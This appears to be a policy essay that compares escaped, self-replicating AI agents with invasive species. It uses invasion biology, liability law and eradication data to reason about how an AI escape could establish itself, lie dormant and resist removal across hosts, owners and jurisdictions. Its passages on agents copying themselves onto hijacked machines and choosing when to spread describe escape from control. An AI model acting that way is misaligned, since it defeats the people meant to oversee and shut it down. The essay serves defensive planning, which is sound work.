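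Even perfectly safe AI could displace people. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock now make up more than 96 percent of the total mass of mammals. Cattle and pigs became so numerous because people cleared forests and fenced grassland to raise them for meat and milk, not because the animals escaped. Wild animals lost their habitat even though the livestock were domesticated, and a clerk could similarly lose work to an obedient AI system that an employer prefers.

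Tracking down stray copies would not help the clerk. Employment law, taxes and limits on which decisions an organisation may hand to AI would be more relevant. Delegation can still be hard to reverse, since a company that gave up AI on its own might lose business to one that kept it.

### What the python laws can teach

Kerri Lynn Stone, a law professor in Florida, and Joshua Stone, a practising lawyer, compare pythons with abandoned machines such as delivery robots and self-driving cars. They imagine a driverless taxi that keeps working after its owner dies, paying for its electricity with its fares. If it injured someone, the victim might have nobody to sue. Florida has the same problem with its pythons. Pet owners or breeders probably released the first few before 1985, but nobody knows who they were, and none of them could have paid for the damage.

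Stone and Stone want the law to assign responsibility for machines before they go astray. They suggest that governments license makers and owners of risky machines, tag each machine, and consider making uncontrolled release a crime. Owners would pay a deposit, refunded after proper disposal. If an owner abandoned a machine, the deposit would go to whoever captured it. Owners might also have to prove control by giving a machine an instruction and having it comply within a set time.

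The inference from pythons to AI works here because it doesn't depend on biology. Someone who releases a python, or starts a self-replicating agent and walks away, has given up control of it and could have prevented the harm far more easily than anyone could repair it later. For an agent that escapes by itself, the closest parallel is the rule in many places that the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful.

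If one robot in a thousand is abandoned and catching it costs $20,000, a $20 fee on each robot covers the cost. An agent that copies itself has no such average cost, because one release might cost nothing and another might cost billions. Compulsory insurance would help, but governments would probably have to cover the worst cases, and they would have a strong reason to forbid the riskiest releases.

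Rewards are also easier to abuse with AI agents than with animals. Florida pays selected hunters an hourly wage plus at least $50 for a python over four feet long and $200 for an active nest. When the French authorities in Hanoi paid for rat tails in 1902, some people bred rats to collect the money. Making a thousand copies of an agent is far easier than breeding a thousand rats, so a reward per deleted copy would be a mistake. Paying people to report how the agents were getting in would be safer.

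Responsibility is hardest to assign when several people contribute. One person may publish the weights, another may train away the refusals, and a third may write the prompt that starts the agent copying itself. The third is most like the pet owner who opened the cage, but may be impossible to identify if the agent runs on hijacked machines. Florida can no longer find out who released its pythons, but a company that hosts a model could use Rana and Singh's records of each agent's lineage to identify the account that started an agent.

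## Which findings about biological invasions still hold

Most findings about biological invasions, unlike the python laws, depend on how organisms live, so each applies to AI agents only if the mechanism behind it also does. Five of these findings are directly relevant to responding to an escape.

### More arrivals make establishment likelier

Propagule pressure covers how many individuals arrive at once and how many times they arrive. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined 56 studies of plants, invertebrates and vertebrates, ranging from tank experiments to worldwide surveys. Populations with more founders were more likely to establish, with an average correlation of about 0.44. Experiments and field records from many places show effects of similar strength, so some critics' suspicion that the pattern came mostly from the well-documented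 release of foreign birds in New Zealand now seems unlikely to be right.

The clearest evidence that larger founding groups are more likely to establish comes from 11 experiments in which researchers released animals in groups of known size. Ten times as many founders meant about 11 times the odds of establishment. If ten founders succeed 20 percent of the time, a hundred would succeed about 74 percent of the time. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 founders. The benefit levels off. In the computer model of plant communities described in *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success*, raising the number of arrivals to 100 a year produced no further invasions.

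One reason numbers matter is that small groups can die out through bad luck. Suppose each member reproduces at rate b and dies at rate d, independently of the others. If b is greater than d, a population with n founders dies out with probability

(d/b)ⁿ.

If births exceed deaths by a quarter, a single founder's line dies out 80 percent of the time, but the lines of ten founders all die out only 11 percent of the time. If births are five times as frequent as deaths, a single founder's line dies out 20 percent of the time, and starting with three founders brings the risk of losing every line below 1 percent. If deaths are at least as frequent as births, the population eventually dies out however many founders it had.

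The same formula applies to AI agents, but the range of 10 to 100 founders probably does not. It comes from animals, many of which need mates and suffer from Allee effects. Cassey and colleagues found some evidence that the number of founders matters less in plants, perhaps because many plants can reproduce alone, as an agent can. A few founders may be enough for agents that copy themselves reliably and are rarely caught.

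The formula also assumes that each arrival succeeds or fails independently, which is not true of identical copies. A thousand copies of one model on one network could count for little more than one arrival, while ten escapes by different models onto different networks would count for nearly ten. Risk estimates should therefore count separate escapes as well as copies.

Cassey and colleagues conclude that managers need to cut releases of a species almost to single figures to be fairly confident that it will not establish. That target would be hard to meet with AI agents because a single incident can involve many agents, such as the roughly 1,200 that joined the message board at OpenAI. But the advice to prevent as many escapes as possible still holds, and it applies to people who launch agents on purpose as well as to companies that lose control of them.

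### Most introductions fail, and a few do great harm

According to the tens rule, about 10 percent of introduced species establish themselves and about 10 percent of those become invasive, so roughly one introduced species in a hundred becomes invasive. The rule dates from 1996 and is based on small groups of species in Britain and Australia.

The tens rule has not held up well. Jeschke (2008) found that mammals and birds both succeed as invaders much more often than the rule predicts (*Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*). Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) later reviewed six major hypotheses and placed the tens rule among the less well supported (*Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*).

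Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, tested the second step of the tens rule with a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants. In well-sampled places, between 7.2 and 33.8 percent of established plants did harm, with an average of 17 percent for countries and 25 percent for continents. *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary from NE CASC, the climate research centre where Pfadenhauer and Bradley work, suggests a "twenties rule" instead, but says the old figure still fits the north-eastern United States and neighbouring parts of Canada, where the rate is 11.1 percent.

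The largest count, from the 2023 IPBES assessment, is more than 37,000 established alien species, of which more than 3,500 have documented harmful effects (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023, *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*).

| Group | Invasive species | Share of established alien species |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1,061 | 6% |
| Invertebrates | 1,852 | 22% |
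| Vertebrates | 461 | 14% |
| Microbes | 141 | 11% |

Overall, a little under 10 percent of established species are invasive. This matches the tens rule, but the share varies widely between groups. The IPBES assessment's share for plants is far below Pfadenhauer and Bradley's, probably because it counts only about a third as many plants as invasive. Because the base rate depends so much on who is counting, it is a weak basis for forecasts about plants, and even more so for forecasts about software.

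These counts also leave out failed introductions, which often go unrecorded. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers know about every attempt. In *Impact of timing on the invasion of synthetic bacterial communities*, three kinds of bacteria persisted in about 24 percent of the communities that researchers added them to. The most successful kind persisted in 39 percent but made up only 3 percent of those communities on average. The least successful persisted in 6 percent but reached 27 percent. An invader's chance of persisting can therefore be a poor guide to how dominant it will become.

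The damage is very uneven too. Roy and colleagues attribute 1,215 documented local extinctions to at least 218 invasive species, about 0.6 percent of all established alien species. The same species can also do much more harm in one place than in another. The sea walnut, a jelly-like animal that eats plankton, contributed to the collapse of anchovy populations in the Black Sea but not in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea.

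The many failures are usually explained by the need for an invader to succeed at several steps in a row. If it has an even chance at each of five steps, it gets through all of them about 3 percent of the time. Software also faces a series of steps, so the same pattern might appear in a digital world.

### Ancient pathogens in a digital world

*Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* (Strona, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) examines what might happen when melting ice releases ancient microbes. The study used Avida, a simulation in which small programs live on a grid, copy their own code with occasional errors, and compete for space and processor time. Some programs are pathogens, which take processor time from the hosts they infect. A pathogen can infect a host only if it can perform at least one of the logical operations the host can.

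The researchers created 100 worlds of 2,500 to 15,000 cells and ran each one 11 times, starting from one host and one pathogen. They saved a pathogen from fairly early in each run. They then repeated the run exactly until a much later point, when the saved pathogen's line had died out, and put copies of the saved pathogen into 5 percent of the cells. They excluded worlds whose pathogens had all died out before the release, which left 748 pairs of runs to compare.

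Only 3.1 percent of the invaders left descendants that lasted at least 50,000 time steps, compared with 5.4 percent of the native pathogen lines. Strona and colleagues still call these invaders exceptionally successful. The invaders that lasted did often take over, making up about 53 percent of the pathogens on average at 50,000 steps.

Most releases hardly affected the hosts. On average, the number of host types differed from the control run by only 0.3 percent. In 1.1 percent of the runs the effect was large, ranging from a 32 percent loss of host types to a 12 percent gain. To see how much of this was chance, the researchers compared pairs of runs with no invader, which differed by between an 11.4 percent loss and a 6.1 percent gain. Releasing a present-day pathogen instead of an ancient one produced changes ranging from a 13.7 percent loss to a 9.3 percent gain. The 32 percent loss is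 well outside both ranges, but the 12 percent gain is not far outside them.

Strona and colleagues could barely predict which releases would matter, even with a complete record of every program. Their best statistical model explained 19 percent of the variation in how long invaders lasted and 12 percent of the variation in how much diversity the hosts gained or lost. Defenders with incomplete data from real networks will probably find prediction even harder.

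The simulation shows that invaders can often fail and occasionally do severe damage in a population made entirely of software. But Avida's designers modelled it on living things, so some of the resemblance to biology is built in. Its pathogens land in random cells and cannot plan, and nobody in the simulation tries to remove them. Each invader also got only one attempt. For these reasons, the 3.1 percent figure is not an estimate of how often escaped AI agents would persist.

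AI agents will probably show the same uneven pattern at first, but their failure rate is unlikely to stay constant. They can learn between attempts, and developers keep releasing more capable models. A successful method can also spread to other populations. The starlings that finally established themselves in New York didn't make it easier for other birds to do so. After a successful AI escape, somebody could publish the prompt, harness and notes behind it the same day, which might abruptly end a long run of failures.

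Even a low rate of serious harm would be worrying if escapes were common. If 1.1 percent of escapes caused a disaster, as in the simulation, 63 independent escapes would give an even chance of at least one. Strona and colleagues make a similar argument about melting glaciers, which release so many microbes that even very rare successes could matter.

### A record of invading elsewhere is a good predictor

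Officials who screen imported species want to know whether a species has already become invasive somewhere else. Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, call this information crucial and highly predictive, citing earlier work on screening. Similarly, in the Avida experiment, pathogens that had been more abundant before they died out tended to last longer after their release, with a correlation of up to 0.48.

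A species' track record is useful because it reflects everything that helped the species succeed, including traits nobody has identified. It helps predict what will happen in the next country because the species changes little when it moves. A plant that has overrun farmland in one warm, dry region has already shown it can survive there, produce seed and travel with people.

A new AI model has no such record, and results from older models can mislead. In Palisade's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 performed far better than Opus 4's results would have suggested.

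A screening rule that treated the absence of a record as reassuring would therefore approve every new model. Testing what a model can do, as RepliBench does, is a better substitute for a record. In Avida, the number and complexity of the operations a pathogen could perform predicted its persistence (correlation 0.56) slightly better than its past success did. That result needs some caution because Avida's rules make infection depend on those operations.

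Once a particular model has established itself somewhere, its record could be more informative than any plant's, because all its copies have the same weights. If the model spread through one company's network, that would be a strong warning to other companies with similar systems. The warning would become less useful as people retrained the model or gave it a new harness, or as companies changed their defences.

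### Populations often stay small for years before they spread

An invader can be present for a long time before anyone regards it as a problem. *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* (Robeck, Essl and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 5,700 plant species in nine regions. The longest delay in the study was 320 years, according to UC Davis' *Invasive plant time bombs*, which also reports that ribwort plantain, a common roadside weed, can take up to 177 years to start expanding. An analysis of 197 other introduced plants, cited in *The impacts of biological invasions*, found delays of 3 to 140 years.

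*Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* gives reason to doubt that such long delays are normal everywhere. An arboretum in Hawai'i recorded when it planted hundreds of introduced species, 23 of which became invasive. The woody species began to spread an average of 14 years after planting and the two herbs after 5, all within a few years of reaching maturity. None began to spread between 23 and 89 years after planting. Exact planting dates make this evidence unusually good, but 23 species in a warm climate, planted close to suitable land, may not be typical. Some of the very long delays elsewhere may include years when a plant was already spreading unnoticed.

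*Population growth lags in introduced species* distinguishes an inherent lag from a prolonged one. An inherent lag is the early part of ordinary exponential growth, when the population is growing steadily but still too small to notice. A plant population that doubles every five years takes 50 years to grow a thousandfold, whereas AI agents might take a month on household devices, or nine hours at the pace of Palisade's simulator.

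In a prolonged lag, the population stays small until something changes. *Early presence of Bythotrephes cederströmii* describes a predatory water flea from Eurasia that remained scarce in four North American lakes for decades before its numbers rose in the 1990s and 2000s. A cool summer in 1992 may have triggered the increase, but the evidence is circumstantial. Roy and colleagues note that a plant or animal may also begin to spread when a competitor disappears or another species arrives that can carry it to new places.

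Several changes could release a small population of AI agents in the same way. Somebody might publish a serious flaw in widely used software, or a better open-weight model. Falling prices could be enough, even if the agents themselves didn't change. Suppose each copy costs $40 a day to run and earns $10, so the population survives only because new escapes keep adding to it. If income stayed the same and costs fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, the copies would cover their costs after six and a half months. If costs fell 40 percent a year, as Zhu estimates, it would take about two years and eight months.

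AI agents could also choose to wait, but old copies might then face improved defences. In Avida, pathogens from further in the past tended to do worse after release.

The Slammer and Conficker worms had no long quiet period, so software doesn't always go through a delay before it spreads. But a small, stable population of AI agents would still be a reason for concern. Plant managers can often revisit a site once a year, but people monitoring AI agents would do better to check again whenever a major flaw or a new open-weight model appears, because either might immediately end the conditions that kept the population small.

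### Removal is easier while the infested area is small

The standard evidence on how infested area affects eradication comes from Rejmánek and Pitcairn's study of attempts to remove weeds in California, published in *Turning the Tide* (Veitch and Clout, 2002). EPPO, an intergovernmental plant protection organisation, gives the success rates in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* (2007). Eradication almost always worked on infestations smaller than a hectare, but it worked on about 30 percent of those between 1 and 100 hectares and about 25 percent of those between 100 and 1,000. Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought success was very unlikely on larger infestations with the money that governments usually spend.

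*When are eradication campaigns successful?* (Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, 2012) reached a similar conclusion in a broader test, covering 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. About half the campaigns succeeded. Of the four factors tested, only the extent of the infestation made a statistically significant difference to success. The other three were the speed of the response, knowledge of the species, and whether the campaign took place on an island.

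The same group later expanded the data to 173 campaigns against 94 species and used a method that searches for cut-off points. Campaigns succeeded 67 percent of the time below 4,905 hectares and 33 percent above. That figure is only where the method divided the data best. The area was also missing for 73 of the campaigns. Pluess and colleagues counted unfinished campaigns as failures, which probably makes large infestations look somewhat harder to remove than they are, because large campaigns take longer.

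There is less evidence on cost. Pluess and colleagues could find the cost of only 35 percent of the first 136 campaigns, so they left cost out of their analysis. They cite a study of six forest moths in New Zealand in which the cost of eradication rose strongly with the affected area. Roy and colleagues conclude that eradication, where feasible, generally costs less than controlling a species indefinitely.

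Eradication is easier in a small area because managers can search all of it, treat every individual and keep new ones out. Veitch and Clout list these among the basic conditions for eradication, along with removing individuals faster than they reproduce. They add that eradication is easiest when the species breeds slowly and has no dormant stage. AI agents seem hard to eradicate on both counts, since they can multiply within days and new copies can be started later from stored weights.

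For software, the closest equivalent to a small area is probably a small number of hosts, owners and jurisdictions. Hosts are the machines that run a copy or could restart one, owners are the people or companies whose cooperation the defenders need, and jurisdictions are the legal systems that may have to approve a search or a shutdown. Physical area matters little because a company may be able to switch off a thousand copies in one building in a minute, while ten copies in ten countries may need ten separate investigations.

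This substitution is a fairly small change, because the measure of extent that Pluess and colleagues found to matter in their first analysis was already close to a count of sites and jurisdictions. They seldom had reliable figures for area, so they used categories. A local infestation had one site, and a regional one had up to ten. A national one usually had more than ten, and an international one involved several countries, or several states or provinces in North America.

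The three numbers can differ greatly. Palisade's chain of copies crossed four countries, but it had only four hosts, all rented by one organisation that could shut them all down. Conficker's million remaining hosts belonged to a vast number of owners in many countries.

Complete removal becomes less likely as the number of owners grows, because every one of them must succeed. If each owner independently has a 99 percent chance of removing every copy, the chance that all of them succeed is 37 percent for 100 owners and less than 1 percent for 500. A single surviving copy could start the growth again. An internet provider or device manufacturer that can act for many customers at once would improve the odds by reducing the number of parties who have to cooperate.

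The effect of involving more jurisdictions is less certain. EPPO warns that eradication becomes more likely to fail as more agencies take part, but in the larger set of campaigns, international efforts did better than national ones. Only 11 campaigns were international, and most targeted high-priority pests that probably attracted more money and attention. They show that countries can cooperate successfully against a serious threat, but they are poor evidence that involving more countries makes removal easier.

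EPPO also describes a way to score the effort that eradicating a weed would take:

effort = A × (L + D + B + C).

A is the area to search, L covers the number of sites and how hard they are to reach, D is how hard the weed is to detect, B is its biology, including how long its seeds survive, and C is how many treatments it needs. For AI agents, A could be the number of machines to search and L the number of owners and jurisdictions. D would cover how well the agents hide, B how fast they copy themselves and what stored copies they leave, and C how often defenders had to clean the same machine. Nobody has tested such a score on AI agents, and EPPO reports tests on only a few agricultural weeds. But the formula helps explain why a large number of machines is so hard to clear, since every other difficulty applies to each of them.

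Isolation matters as well as size. Roy and colleagues report that 88 percent of eradication attempts on 998 islands succeeded, whereas most attempts in the sea and in connected waterways failed. The internet is more like a connected waterway, while a company's closed network is more like a greenhouse. Pluess and colleagues found a success rate of 92 percent in greenhouses and suggest that growers act quickly because their own crops are at stake. A company whose servers are at risk has a similar incentive, but the owner of an infected TV box may never notice a problem.

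In smaller infestations, campaigns that banned the movement of possibly infested material succeeded nearly 90 percent of the time. Internet providers could similarly try to block the transfer of model files from infected machines, although this would not stop anyone from starting a new population with a downloaded open-weight model.

If managers cannot remove a species completely, they can aim for what *Species eradication for ecosystem restoration* calls functional eradication, which means keeping numbers low enough to prevent serious harm, often at selected sites. The paper gives the example of using traps and extra predators to protect the most valuable waters from the rusty crayfish. Defenders could similarly concentrate on keeping AI agents out of hospitals, power stations and data centres while accepting that some would survive on household devices. This would be a poor choice if the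 surviving agents, unlike crayfish, could keep improving or prepare further attacks.

### Verdicts on the five findings

| Finding | Mechanism | Difference that affects it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| More arrivals make establishment likelier | Larger groups are less likely to die out by chance, and repeated arrivals give more opportunities | Agents need no mate, and copies of one model can all fail together | Holds in altered form: separate escapes matter as well as numbers, and the range of 10 to 100 founders does not carry over |
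| Most introductions fail, and a few do great harm | An invader has to succeed at several steps in a row, and the damage depends on where it arrives | Agents can plan and learn, and people can share a successful method | Holds in altered form: harm is likely to be uneven, but the tens rule gives no usable failure rate |
| A record of invading elsewhere is a good predictor | A species keeps the traits that helped it succeed before | New models have no record, and developers replace or retrain them quickly | Fails for new models, but could hold strongly for a model that has already established itself |
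| Populations often stay small for years before they spread | Early growth is hard to notice, or conditions keep numbers down until something changes | Agents copy themselves quickly and can choose to wait, and software conditions can change overnight | Holds in altered form: delays may last hours or months and end suddenly |
| Removal is cheaper and likelier to succeed while the infested area is small | Managers can search the whole area, treat every individual and prevent a return | Copies are not spread over land, and stored weights can restart a population | Holds in altered form: hosts, owners and jurisdictions replace hectares, and public weights make a return hard to prevent |
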